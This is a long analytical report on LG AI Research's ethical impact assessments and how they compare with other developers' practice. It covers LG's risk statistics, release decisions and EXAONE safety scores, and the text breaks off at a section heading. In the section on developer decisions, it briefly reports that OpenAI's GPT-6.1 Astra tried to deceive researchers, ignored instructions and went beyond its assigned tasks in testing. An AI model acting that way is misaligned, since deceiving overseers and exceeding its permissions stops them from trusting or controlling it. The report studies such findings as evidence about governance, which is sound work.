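LG tried out its process in 2022 and 2023. The early version had three steps and covered only selected projects, according to LG AI Research's *“Accountability Report on AI Ethics” Released, Highlighting a Year of Progress* (2024). Experts looked for ethical problems, ranked them by how risky and how hard to solve they were, and checked that the team had dealt with them. In 2024, LG made the assessment compulsory for all its research projects, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG Presents AI Technology Enhancing Data Reliability at 'Paris AI Summit'*.

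The current version has five stages, which LG describes in LG AI Research's *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026):

1. The project team answers a survey about the project, which gives a first estimate of its overall risk.
2. The team describes possible problems as concrete scenarios, under the headings of data, model, system and stakeholders.
3. It works out mitigations for the risks it has found.
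4. It gives each mitigation a priority: P0 (highest), P1 (high), P2 (medium to long term) or P3 (optional). It also names someone to carry out the work and sets a deadline.
5. At the end of the project, staff record whether the team implemented each mitigation, and they document the whole assessment.

Some of the survey questions are broad. *Ethical Issues Surrounding the Future of AI in Education* (Kim, 2024), a slide presentation by LG's principal policy officer, gives six examples. One is whether the finished project could cause anyone physical harm, mental distress, economic damage or human rights problems. Another is whether the people affected include children, older people, disabled people, people with little education or workers in insecure jobs. The rest cover high-risk uses, sensitive data, misuse, and whether the dataset represents different populations and regions. A team building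 the recruitment chatbot would have several chances to notice that it might mark down applicants from poorer provinces.

LG's process also requires teams to name someone to act on the risks they identify and to check later whether that person has done so, whereas CEN's procedure ends with recommendations to a project manager. But none of LG's five stages requires a team to consult the people its project may affect.

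Another weakness is that priorities depend on how important a problem is and how hard it is to solve, but LG doesn't explain how teams combine the two. For example, a language model's tendency to generate made-up facts is serious but very hard to fix. A team might reasonably mark it P2, for the medium to long term, and release the model in the meantime.

### What the teams found

In 2024, LG assessed more than 70 projects and identified 229 risks, of which 46% concerned data, according to LG AI Research's *[AI Accountability Report on AI Ethics EP.2] Responsible AI*. The main worries were copyright and the privacy of sensitive data. In 2025, it assessed about 60 projects and identified 219 risks, and the share concerning data rose to 60%.

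LG found an average of between three and four risks per project in both years. That would be very few for a general-purpose language model, given that Silva and colleagues asked developers about 24 risks for each model. But many of LG's projects may have a much narrower purpose, and LG doesn't report how many of the risks concerned EXAONE.

The larger share for data may only reflect a different mix of projects. *글로벌 AI 규범의 변화와 대응* (Kim, 2024), a set of slides for a software industry conference, breaks down the 2024 risks by type of project. Data accounted for 36% of the risks in basic research, 43% in applied research, 45% in development with partners and 69% in LG's other development projects. If these other development projects made up more of LG's work in 2025, data's overall share would have risen even if the risks in each type of project stayed the same.

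The table shows the 2025 results. LG doesn't publish the counts in the last column, but they are the only whole numbers that match its percentages, assuming each risk has a single outcome.

| Category | Share of risks | Leading items, as a share of all risks | Implementation rate | Probable count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 60% | Unrepresentative data (19%), copyright (13%), poorly managed preprocessing (13%) | 85.5% | 112 of 131 |
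| System | 18% | Unclear roles and responsibilities (14%) | 77.5% | 31 of 40 |
| Model | 13% | Open-source licences (8%), limited explainability (5%) | 82.14% | 23 of 28 |
| Stakeholders | 9% | No clear definition of the end user (8%) | 70% | 14 of 20 |
| All | 100% | | 82.19% | 180 of 219 |

Copyright, licences and unclear responsibilities together account for 35% of the risks. These are ethical matters, since authors may lose income and victims need to know who has to put things right, but they could also involve LG in lawsuits or disputes with business partners. Concern about responsibilities rose from 8% to 14% in a year, which LG attributes to its growing number of outside partnerships.

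The seven items in the table make up 80% of the total, and none of them is directly about a model's output. LG lists misuse by users and harm to stakeholders among the problems that teams look for. But if about 17 of the 20 stakeholder risks were undefined end users, only two or three can have been about harm to anyone. Excluding unclear responsibilities, only nine or ten system risks remain to cover misuse, unreliable performance and everything else.

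Unrepresentative data comes closest, because a model trained mostly on one group's writing may serve other groups badly. LG's examples suggest that some of these risks were more technical. One mitigation was to train on database queries in more varied formats, which makes a product more reliable but has little to do with social groups. Another was to measure and reduce a model's bias.

The project assessments identified few risks of harmful answers, but LG searches for these mainly in a separate programme. Its own risk taxonomy has 226 kinds of risk in four areas: universal human values (55), social safety (75), Korean sensitivities (60) and future risks (36). Each kind has five criteria, and a response fails if it breaks any of them. LG's staff and outside specialists use the taxonomy for red teaming in six languages, and LG says it has trained its models on the weaknesses they found.

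Keeping the two programmes apart could still cause problems. A red team might find that a model favours applicants from Seoul without knowing that another team plans to use the model for hiring. LG reports that the red team's findings are added to the taxonomy and the training data, but it doesn't describe a formal process for using them in the project assessments.

The headings may also have influenced the results. Johnson and Heidari's students tended to worry about whatever their template mentioned, and three of LG's four headings refer to parts of the technology. A researcher who has spent months preparing a dataset can list its flaws more easily than what might happen to a stranger, especially when the team hasn't settled who will use the product.

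### How LG followed up

LG gives the most detail about copyright. It built an AI agent called EXAONE Nexus, which traces a dataset back to its original sources and grades the legal risk. LG used it to examine 2,852 datasets whose licences appeared to allow commercial use, and concluded that only 605 (21.2%) were safe for training commercial AI. The others contained material copied from the web without permission, or output from other companies' AI tools whose terms forbid using it to build a competitor.

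LG measured Nexus's accuracy at tracing sources as 81%, compared with 64% for human lawyers. Lawyers still make the final legal judgement, and about 40 from large firms helped check Nexus's legal reasoning. Nexus is now a compulsory check for every model LG develops, according to *LG AI연구원, AI 학습 데이터 저작권 분석 기술로 국가지식재산위원장상* (Hwang, 2026), a news story based on the company's statements. LG has also published the ratings of some 20,000 datasets, so other researchers can dispute them. LG doesn't claim that the project assessments led it to build Nexus, but Nexus addresses one of the problems they found most often.

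The other mitigations include reviewing individual datasets and having several people label the same data and compare their answers. To address unclear responsibilities, teams defined each partner's role and held regular progress meetings. A team can complete such a measure by holding the meetings, even if no one learns who must repair a faulty model.

LG's overall implementation rate rose from 80.97% in 2024 to 82.19% in 2025. LG highlights the increase of 1.22 percentage points in a chart, although the Korean edition, LG AI Research's *2025 LG AI 윤리 책무성 보고서*, calls it slight. At the 2024 rate, staff would have completed about 177 measures in 2025 instead of 180.

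A difference of three measures could easily be chance. Suppose each year's rate rests on about 220 measures. This is an assumption, because LG doesn't publish either denominator. The figure fits 2025 well, but the 2024 rate can't be a share of that year's 229 risks, since no whole number out of 229 gives 80.97% (183 out of 226 would). The standard error of the difference, which indicates how much it would typically vary by chance, is then:

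√(0.81 × 0.19 ÷ 220 + 0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 220) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points

The increase is only a third of that, so it is not evidence of improvement. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 8.5. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because measures in the same project tend to succeed or fail together, and one postponement can leave several unfinished.

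The differences between categories are also uncertain. Stakeholder risks had the lowest rate of completed measures (70%), which is a little worrying because this category most directly concerns the people affected. But it contained only about 20 risks, so two more completed measures would have raised the rate to 80%.

LG says that most of the unfinished measures belonged to projects it had postponed or carried over, or were ones it planned to implement in a follow-up project. The delay is harmless if nobody is using the product yet, but if the first version is already in use, people face the risk until LG implements the measure. LG doesn't separate these cases or report how many of the measures left over from 2024 it completed in 2025.

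### What an 82% implementation rate can hide

LG gives every mitigation a priority but doesn't publish the implementation rate for each priority level. About 39 of the 219 measures were unfinished in 2025, for an overall implementation rate of 82%. If 20 of the 219 had been P0, the most urgent level, that overall rate would be possible whether staff had completed all 20 or none of them. A table with four more numbers would resolve this, and LG presumably has the data.

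The rate also covers only the risks that teams noticed. A team that overlooks the most difficult problem has one fewer measure to complete and may get a better score. LG could estimate how many risks its teams miss by having a second team independently assess some of the same projects. Suppose the first team finds ten risks and the second finds eight, including five of the first team's ten. If the second team found half of all the risks, as it did with the first team's, there are about 16 in total. The two teams found 13 of them, so they missed about three. The true number missed would probably be higher, because colleagues who use the same questionnaire are likely to overlook the same risks.

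The rate also doesn't show whether the completed mitigations worked or prevented harm. LG publishes safety scores for its main language models, but these don't show the effect of any particular mitigation.

Other organisations have made the results sound better than they are. The Asia Business Daily wrote that LG had "identified and addressed" the 229 risks from 2024, although LG AI Research had publicly acknowledged that it had not resolved them all. IEEE Standards Association's *LG AI Research’s 2025 Ethical Priorities* describes the 2025 result as "closing" about 82% of the risks, which equates carrying out a measure with eliminating the risk.

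IEEE, an international engineering body, also partners with LG to certify the ethics of AI products. LG AI Research is an authorised assessor in the scheme and assessed a home hub made by its sister company, LG Electronics. The hub became the first AI product to receive the certificate. LG AI Research may have assessed the hub carefully, but buyers who see an IEEE certificate would probably expect the assessor to come from outside the manufacturer's group.

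LG doesn't report any outside audit of its project assessments. Its ethics committee makes the final decisions on ethical issues. The English edition of the 2025 report lists only internal executives as members, while the Korean edition also lists outside advisers. Neither edition explains what these advisers do or whether they see the completed assessments.

### What staff thought

LG surveyed its staff about AI ethics in 2023 and 2024. Staff rated the need for AI ethics at 4.6 in both years, apparently out of 5. Their rating of how well they followed LG's ethics principles rose from 3.8 to 4.0, and their rating of the laboratory as a whole rose from 3.8 to 4.2. LG took these increases as a sign that its assessments, seminars and annual reports were having an effect. The survey can't show which of these activities helped, and people may be generous when rating themselves and their employer.

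LG has no comparable score for 2025 because it now runs the full survey only in even-numbered years. In March and April 2025, it instead interviewed nine employees from research, service planning and management. It also spoke to researchers who had assessed their own projects that year. Nine people are too few to measure opinion, but the interviews are more informative than the survey scores because the participants described specific problems.

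Most participants considered the assessment essential. They said it made them think about copyright, legal liability and the effects of biased data, which they tended to overlook while trying to improve performance. One called it a kind of insurance. A computer vision researcher said the question about end users had been a reminder that those users were ultimately ordinary citizens, which led to more careful thought about how the project would affect them. This is a small change of the kind an ethical impact assessment is meant to produce.

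The main complaint was that some questions were ambiguous. Researchers hesitated over their answers and asked for examples. The ambiguity casts doubt on the yearly totals, since two teams with the same problem might record different numbers of risks. Researchers also wanted somewhere to note the reasons for their answers. Without such notes, a later reviewer may see that a team considered a risk low but not know why.

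Some employees still thought safety reduced performance, and some asked whether LG's standards went beyond what the law requires. One hoped the assessment would become a practical tool that improved research "rather than just a formality to complete". Employees suggested a shorter procedure for early research and minor features, and a stricter one for products about to reach customers. They also wanted to choose when to do the assessment, for example while collecting data, when risks may be easier to spot.

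LG adopted much of this advice. It planned to introduce a two-track system in 2026, taking account of the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act. High-risk or high-impact projects would get a rigorous assessment, and ordinary research and simple improvements would get a quicker one. This should leave more time for projects that could do serious damage, and researchers may take the process more seriously if trivial changes no longer require a long form.

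Someone has to choose the track before the full assessment, and a general-purpose model could be mistaken for ordinary research because nobody has yet used it to reject a job applicant or advise a patient. LG would be wise to put every foundation model on the stricter track, whatever its intended use. Using separate tracks will also make the 2026 results harder to compare with earlier ones, because a drop in the number of risks might only mean that more projects took the shorter form.

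### What other developers disclose

In the year to June 2026, Microsoft supported more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 of generative AI products and features, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). The second figure is about ten every working day, so many of these reviews must have been fairly routine. The totals don't separate out the reviews that found a serious problem. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) adds that pre-release reviews covered every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service and every release of its own Phi models.

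Microsoft's categories are better suited than LG's to a model with many possible uses. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* entry defines sensitive uses as those that could significantly affect people or society, for example by affecting people's opportunities in life, physical safety or human rights. A team with such a project has to notify a central office and go through extra checks. The company's impact assessment also guides teams to consider "unsupported uses", which are foreseeable uses they haven't designed or tested the system for. For a general chatbot, hiring might be one.

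According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* web page, the company also consulted outsiders before releasing Copilot Health, which answers health questions. More than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries, as well as everyday users, judged whether the product was clear, helpful and safe.

Google discloses more about how its models behave, as in the Gemini 3.7 Flash card, than about what its assessments find. Its Gemini reports don't count the risks or the completed mitigations. LG's project figures show what employees did but not how any product changed. A reader would need both kinds of information to judge whether an assessment had worked.

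KT, the Korean telecommunications company, also concentrates on its models' answers, but it describes more fully how it checks its own judgements. In the *Responsible AI Technical Report*, several evaluators grade the same response separately, and KT measures how far their agreement exceeds chance using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If evaluators agreed 90% of the time when chance alone would give 60%, kappa would be (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.75. KT orders a further evaluation if kappa is below 0.75. KT's own experts then review the grades, with two language models as an additional check.

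Evaluators can agree and still be wrong, particularly if they have all had the same training. Even so, LG could borrow the idea with little effort by asking two people to complete the survey separately for a few projects. If their answers often differed, LG would know which questions to rewrite and how much weight to give its yearly totals.

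## Do the findings change or stop a release?

Assessors usually only make recommendations, and the developer's executives decide whether to release the model. A deployer can refuse to buy the model or ask for changes first. A regulator can sometimes order changes or a withdrawal, but it often learns of a problem only after people have started using the product.

Whoever decides has five main options:

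| Decision | When it makes sense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Release unchanged | The remaining risks are small, or existing models already pose them | If the assessors ranked the risks wrongly, nothing protects the victims |
| Release with changes | Retraining, a filter or clearer instructions would lower the risk | The developer has to test again, because one repair can cause another fault |
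| Restrict access | The danger depends on who uses the model | It works only while the developer keeps control of the weights |
| Delay | The team needs time for repairs or further tests | A rival's launch may cut the delay short |
| Cancel | No affordable repair lowers the risk enough | The same fault may return in the next version |

Developers rarely say publicly that an ethical impact assessment led them to change or stop a release. LG, for example, mentions that it postponed some projects only to explain why their mitigations were unfinished. The better-documented cases involve safety tests, privacy assessments and the risk assessments that EU law requires of large online platforms.

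### When the developer decides

OpenAI cancelled a model in 2026 because of results from its own tests. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). During internal testing, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which drew on a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. Such tests, known as alignment tests, check whether a model does what its developer intends.

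Here a finding clearly stopped a release. It is harder to say how much harm this prevented, because people who would have used GPT-6.1 Astra used something else. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026), so for customers the cancellation was in effect a delay of about a month. Scores for both models on the same tests would show whether the later one had fewer of these faults.

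A company has more reason to act on a finding that its model deceives its developer than on many ethical findings, because such a model endangers every customer and the developer itself. By contrast, employers may never notice if a model they pay for marks down job applicants from poorer provinces.

Ethical findings also tend to lack a pass mark. When OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users in April 2025, it gave its testers' unease less weight than the good scores. A developer can make an ethical finding harder to overrule by setting a limit before it sees the results. For example, if a model might be used to sort job applications, the developer could forbid its use in hiring unless candidates from every province win at least 45% of their paired comparisons.

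### When a regulator steps in

Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, launched a chatbot called My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and extended it to all UK users on 19 April. My AI ran on OpenAI's language model, so Snap was the deployer. Three days before the launch, Snap completed a data protection impact assessment, as UK law requires. The fullest account of what followed is *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO.

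In this first assessment, Snap wrote that My AI's risks were greater for users aged 13 to 17. It rated harm to them as probable and significant but listed no extra measures to protect them. It rated the risk remaining after its general safeguards as "high" and marked it as accepted. Over the next seven weeks, teenagers made up about 35% of the chatbot's daily users in the UK.

A company that expects a high risk to remain has to consult the regulator before it starts. Snap didn't, and it repeated the "high" rating in three more versions of the assessment, the last dated 26 May. It later said the rating was a mistake, because staff had concluded at meetings just before the launch that the remaining risk was medium. The ICO accepted this based on a senior executive's signed statement, but remarked that Snap had missed the error four times in a process it called rigorous.

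Neither version of events suggests that the assessment guided the launch. If Snap was right about the mistake, nobody involved in the decision read the document closely enough to notice that it contradicted them. If Snap was wrong, it knew of a high risk to children and launched anyway.

In October 2023, the regulator provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks, particularly to children (ICO, 2023). It proposed to stop Snap from using British users' data for My AI until it produced a proper assessment. Snap sent a fifth version of its assessment on 22 November, nearly nine months after the launch. This version gave reasons for each rating, considered alternative safeguards, and covered harms well beyond privacy, such as biased answers and teenagers becoming lonely because they relied too much on the chatbot.

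Snap also changed some of the product. In December, it revised the notice shown to first-time users of My AI. For months, the notice had lacked a warning against sharing sensitive information, even though Snap's early assessments had counted that warning as a safeguard. By February 2024, parents could switch the chatbot off on their child's account. The regulator can't be credited with every safeguard in the fifth assessment, though. In July 2023, before the provisional finding, Snap told the regulator that it was already informing OpenAI's model when a user was aged 13 to 17.

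All these changes came after release. The regulator decided that the fifth assessment met the legal requirements and issued no order, though it called the investigation a "warning shot for industry" (ICO, 2024). It didn't rule on whether Snap's wider use of personal data was lawful or test whether teenagers were any safer.

Unlike Snap, the social network X seems not to have assessed its built-in chatbot, Grok. In late 2025 and early 2026, users had Grok edit photographs to undress the people in them, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks that their services pose to society.

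On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed Grok's risks. It is also examining whether X sent the required separate report before adding Grok's functions to the platform, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). At the same time, the Commission extended an older case to cover X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts, PPC Land reported. By early December, the Commission had not reached a decision on Grok.

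Vergnolle found no mention of Grok in any of X's three annual risk reports. X treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of age checks and access controls. In one report, it called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread as a low risk. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. The Commission may disagree, but if she is right, X avoided an unwelcome finding by leaving Grok out of its assessments. Any developer could do the same by thoroughly assessing its language model but not the image editor it sells alongside.

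Finding the risk might not have been enough. According to Vergnolle, internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, although the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. A team that small could not have dealt with many problems, however clearly an assessor had described them.

The European Commission has also accused Meta of doing too little about a risk it had identified. On 3 December 2026, the Commission provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. The risk stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments, according to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The case concerns platforms, not a generative model, though some of the advertisements used AI-generated images of public figures.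 Meta can still contest the finding. If the Commission confirms it, the fine could reach 6% of Meta's worldwide annual turnover.

### When a customer refuses

A large customer can act sooner than a regulator because it doesn't have to prove that anyone broke the law. In December 2024, two Dutch bodies published a privacy assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts and summarises text in Microsoft's office programs and can draw on an organisation's internal documents. The two bodies were SURF, the IT cooperative for education and research, and SLM, which manages the central government's dealings with Microsoft and other large suppliers.

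The assessors found four high risks in Microsoft's Copilot. Under its agreement with the Dutch government, Microsoft should handle personal data only as its customers instruct. According to Privacy-Web, the assessors concluded that Microsoft also processed data outside those instructions and was not open about this. Another risk was that Copilot might write something false about a person, which could harm them economically or socially. SURF advised its members not to use Copilot for the time being, and SLM advised against using it until Microsoft had dealt with all four risks.

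Microsoft had good reason to listen to SURF and SLM because they help buy technology for all of Dutch education and central government. In *Microsoft Update*, a notice from Microsoft, De Ranitz describes the assessment as support for that purchasing role. Each university or ministry still has to assess its own uses, but it doesn't have to investigate Microsoft or negotiate with the company alone.

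Nine months later, after long negotiations with Microsoft, SURF lowered two of the four high risks to medium, PPC Land reported. Privacy Company, which reassessed Copilot for SURF, counted two medium and nine low risks and gave the product only an amber light in its *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025). SURF and SLM reviewed Copilot again in May 2026 and did not change their advice, according to Kimmijser's *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (2026). Kimmijser, who works for Microsoft, stresses that responsible use remains possible.

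This is better evidence than a developer's own implementation rate, because the assessors worked for the customer and graded the risks both before and after the changes. But a lower grade doesn't prove that fewer people came to harm. Assessors can check fairly directly whether Microsoft has limited and explained its use of data. To find out whether Copilot makes fewer false statements about people, someone would have to test its answers before and after the changes.

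Copilot was already available when the assessment appeared. According to Cursor's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s Copilot*, fifty employees of Eindhoven University of Technology had been trying it since May 2024, in a pilot that SURF coordinated with twenty other institutions. Microsoft's changes came too late for those early users, but in time for staff at institutions that had followed SURF's advice.

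### How far the cases apply to ethical assessments

None of these decisions followed from a full ethical impact assessment, so each case supports only part of the claim that such assessments change releases.

| Case | Kind of review | What probably applies to ethical assessments | What may not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Developer's safety tests, before release | A developer will sometimes give up a launch because of its own staff's findings | Test failures are easier to act on than a judgement about harm to outsiders |
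| My AI | Deployer's privacy assessment, begun before release and corrected afterwards | A company can fill in the form and launch without relying on what it wrote | The regulator could demand the document and threaten to halt the service |
| Grok | Platform's yearly risk assessment, required by law | Assessors can miss a harm because someone left the product out | The law obliged X to look for risks, whereas most ethical assessments are voluntary |
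| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Customers' privacy assessment, after release | Outside assessors can win changes if they represent enough buyers | Contracts limit what a supplier may do with data, but seldom cover wider social harms |

The Dutch case comes closest to an ethical impact assessment. SLM Rijk's government memo *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) covers an assessment of fundamental rights as well as the privacy assessment. Both Dutch bodies could also tell their members not to use the product, an option that an ethical assessor inside a company doesn't have.

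Privacy assessments overlap with ethical ones more than one would expect from their name, as the fifth version of Snap's assessment shows. But they still begin with personal data, and an assessor who looks only at that data may miss harms to people the model holds no data about. For example, a model can damage someone's job prospects by giving a recruiter a plausible but prejudiced description of people from their province.

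The cases also suggest that findings have the most influence when someone can hurt the company's business. The British regulator could have halted My AI, and the Dutch bodies could keep customers away from Copilot. OpenAI's decision is an exception, as far as outsiders can tell, though the company may have feared the damage from releasing a deceptive model. A voluntary assessment that nobody outside the company will read creates no such pressure, so its effect depends on whether the executives care about the findings.

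### What outsiders can see

Even regulators can struggle to obtain an assessment. When the ICO informally asked Snap for its assessment of My AI, the company declined, calling it a "live document" that it was still updating. After the ICO made a formal demand, Snap first supplied redacted versions, then handed over complete copies of the first four versions on 5 June 2023, more than three months after My AI launched. The number of people who used the chatbot is still withheld from the published decision.

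The public has less power to insist on seeing risk reports. In September 2023, a journalist asked the European Commission for X's first report, and the Commission refused in order to protect X's commercial interests, according to the European Ombudsman, which handles complaints about EU bodies. That December, the Commission opened an investigation of X that relied partly on the same report. Vergnolle discovered that Grok was missing from X's reports only because she was later able to study three of them.

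The broadest evidence on models in general comes from Reuel and colleagues, who scored 186 release reports for detail and counted how often developers published no evaluation in each category. The last column below shows how many outside evaluations they recorded, counting each model in each source separately.

| Category | Release reports with no evaluation | Evaluations by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
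| Bias and representational harms | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Disparate performance | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Data and content moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

Much of the work by outsiders examined offensive or dangerous output, which anyone with access to a model can test for, and none of it examined labour. Not all of the 248 later sources are independent. Outsiders alone produced 211, developers wrote 17 about their own models, and in the other 20 a developer compared its models with rivals' models.

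Google had the highest average score for detail of any developer, at 1.30 out of 3. xAI, which makes Grok, scored zero in every category for all three of its models in the study. xAI may have tested them privately, but before the scandal a customer would have found nothing about bias, harmful content or privacy in their release reports.

Developers' reasons for silence were often commercial or political. One interviewee said bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said companies leave out environmental impacts because they "don't want to make themselves look bad".

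The researchers gathered these documents between July and October 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about 2026 models. The average for new releases rose from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third, which suggests some improvement, although the later figure covers only 11 models. A developer could also earn a perfect score by describing its tests in full, without saying whether the results changed the model or delayed its release.

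### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Successful assessments are easy to miss. If assessors find private medical letters in a training set and engineers delete them, the developer has nothing to announce and may not want people to know it had collected the letters. Companies also have a strong incentive to keep ignored findings private, because a document showing that executives knew about a danger could help a victim sue. The public hears about an ignored finding mainly when the harm becomes a scandal, a regulator investigates or an employee talks to a reporter.

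The proportion of good outcomes among famous cases can therefore be badly misleading. Consider two imaginary industries, each with 100 serious findings:

| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that developers acted on before release | 60 | 20 |
| Of these, how many became public | 2 | 8 |
| Findings that developers ignored | 40 | 80 |
| Of these, how many became public | 8 | 2 |
| Success rate among public cases | 20% | 80% |
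| True success rate | 60% | 20% |

Anyone who knew only the ten public cases in each industry would wrongly think Industry B was more responsible. Industry A's developers repair most faults quietly, so the public hears mainly about its few failures. Industry B's developers publicise their good deeds, and the people they harm rarely discover what happened.

The real cases have the same problem. Regulators and customers usually examine products they can already see, while developers make earlier changes in private. So although three of the four cases involve a product already in use, they don't show that most changes come after release. OpenAI's cancellation became known because the press reported it and the company confirmed it. If OpenAI had instead retrained the model for another month and launched it under the same name, outsiders might have seen only a slightly late release.

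A fairer estimate would use assessments chosen without knowing their outcomes. A regulator or independent auditor could draw 30 at random from a developer's archive, then check what the team found and what happened to the product. If 12 had led to a real change before release, the estimated rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 59%. That range is wide, but the sample would cover fixes that were never publicized and warnings that were ignored. Microsoft could go further and publish how many of its reviews of sensitive uses ended in approval, changes, delay or refusal.

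## Are later model versions less harmful because of the assessment?

Newer EXAONE models usually do better on safety tests than older ones, but very little published evidence connects the improvement to LG's ethical impact assessment. The largest gain followed a change in how LG trained its models, and LG didn't mention an assessment when it reported that gain. LG also ran all the tests itself, including those that other organisations wrote.

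| Model | Date of report | Parameters | Does LG mention an ethical impact assessment? | Published safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.0 | August 2024 | 7.8 billion | Yes | LG's red-team test; a Korean government test |
| EXAONE 3.5 | December 2024 | 2.4, 7.8 and 32 billion | Yes | The same government test |
| EXAONE 4.0 | July 2025 | 1.2 and 32 billion | No | None |
| K-EXAONE | January 2026 | 236 billion | No | KGC-Safety, which is LG's own; WildJailbreak |
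| K-EXAONE 2.0 | August 2026 | 750 billion | Not in the model card | KGC-Safety; ROK-FORTRESS |

### The same test for EXAONE 3.0 and 3.5

*EXAONE 3.0 7.8B Instruction Tuned Language Model* and *EXAONE 3.5* each give results for a 7.8-billion-parameter model on the same 10,000 multiple-choice questions, which South Korea's science ministry and a government agency provided. The two models also have the same basic structure, so this is the fairest comparison of any two versions.

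Each question has five possible answers, three of them acceptable. One question is whether everyone in an area with low heating costs has a low income. The wrong answers are that they do and that such areas tend to be poorer, while one acceptable answer is that there is no evidence for this. A model that picked answers at random would score 60%, so a score of 80% is only halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

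| Category | Questions | EXAONE 3.0, 7.8B | EXAONE 3.5, 7.8B | EXAONE 3.5, 32B | EXAONE 3.5, 2.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 2,710 | 76.9% | 83.5% | 86.0% | 67.4% |
| Hate | 3,663 | 83.7% | 86.9% | 90.0% | 72.2% |
| Illegal content | 1,126 | 89.5% | 89.6% | 92.9% | 80.3% |
| Sensitive topics | 2,501 | 84.6% | 83.9% | 81.2% | 74.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 82.8% | 85.6% | 87.1% | 72.2% |

The 7.8-billion-parameter model's errors fell from about 1,720 to 1,440, a drop of 16% (280 ÷ 1,720). The standard error of the difference between the two scores is:

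√(0.828 × 0.172 ÷ 10,000 + 0.856 × 0.144 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points

The score rose by 2.8 points, more than five times the standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

About 180 of the 280 errors that disappeared were on bias questions, and most of the rest were on hate questions. Results for illegal content barely changed. The score for sensitive topics fell by 0.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

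LG's assessment partly fits this pattern. LG says its assessment of EXAONE 3.5 identified discrimination against disadvantaged groups as a risk, along with harmful content and deliberate misuse. To reduce bias, staff documented how they processed the training data, followed a standard procedure and checked a small sample by hand. The bias score then rose more than any other score.

But the test itself could have prompted the same work. Bias was the weakest category in August 2024, so it had the most room to improve, and any engineer who saw the results had a reason to work on it. LG doesn't report what the score would have been without the data checks.

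EXAONE 3.5 was also a better model in general. LG trained the 7.8-billion-parameter version on 9 trillion tokens instead of 8 trillion and changed the later stages of training. On Arena-Hard, a test in which one AI model compares another's answers with those of an older version of GPT-4, EXAONE's win rate rose from 46.8% to 68.7%. A model that understands questions better may reject prejudiced answers more often, even if nobody has worked on reducing prejudice. But general ability can't be the whole explanation, because the model's results didn't improve on illegal content or sensitive topics.

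The most relevant result for the recruitment agency is the score on regional bias, which rose from 76.4% to 84.6%. This improvement is encouraging but, as the regional tests by Di and colleagues showed, it doesn't mean the model would treat two candidates equally.

### The small model and the red-team test

Model size made much more difference than the change of version. LG released three sizes of EXAONE 3.5 together and describes the same assessment and mitigations for all of them, yet the 2.4-billion-parameter model scored 13.4 points lower than the 7.8-billion one. That gap is almost five times as large as the gain from EXAONE 3.0 to 3.5.

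The smallest model made about 2,780 errors, over 1,000 more than the older EXAONE 3.0. It scored 56.7% on political affiliation bias, no better than random guessing. A developer who replaced EXAONE 3.0 with this newer model to save memory would probably have made their product less safe.

LG published these figures, acknowledged that there was "still room for improvement" and released the model anyway. The disclosure helps deployers who can run a larger model instead. Someone building an app for a cheap phone needs to know whether other small models are safer, but LG doesn't give rivals' scores on this test. The report therefore doesn't show whether the release exposed people to more harmful answers or replaced a less safe model.

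Larger models don't score higher on everything either. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 2.7 points lower than the 7.8-billion-parameter one on sensitive topics, a gap about two and a half times its standard error.

For EXAONE 3.0, LG also published results from in-house red teaming, in which the model had to write its own answers. The model passed 84% of the cases and failed 10%. LG counted the other 6% as skipped because the answers were off-topic. The failure rate was 16% for hate and 1% for personal information. LG thought the model failed mainly because its training had encouraged it to be as helpful as possible.

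This test is closer to ordinary use than multiple choice, because real users don't give a chatbot three acceptable answers to pick from. Repeating it on EXAONE 3.5 would have been a good way to check whether that model behaved better, but LG didn't publish a repeat, so the 84% describes one model at one time. The same team wrote the questions and judged the answers, so another team might have got a different figure.

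### Why did EXAONE 4.0 score so low?

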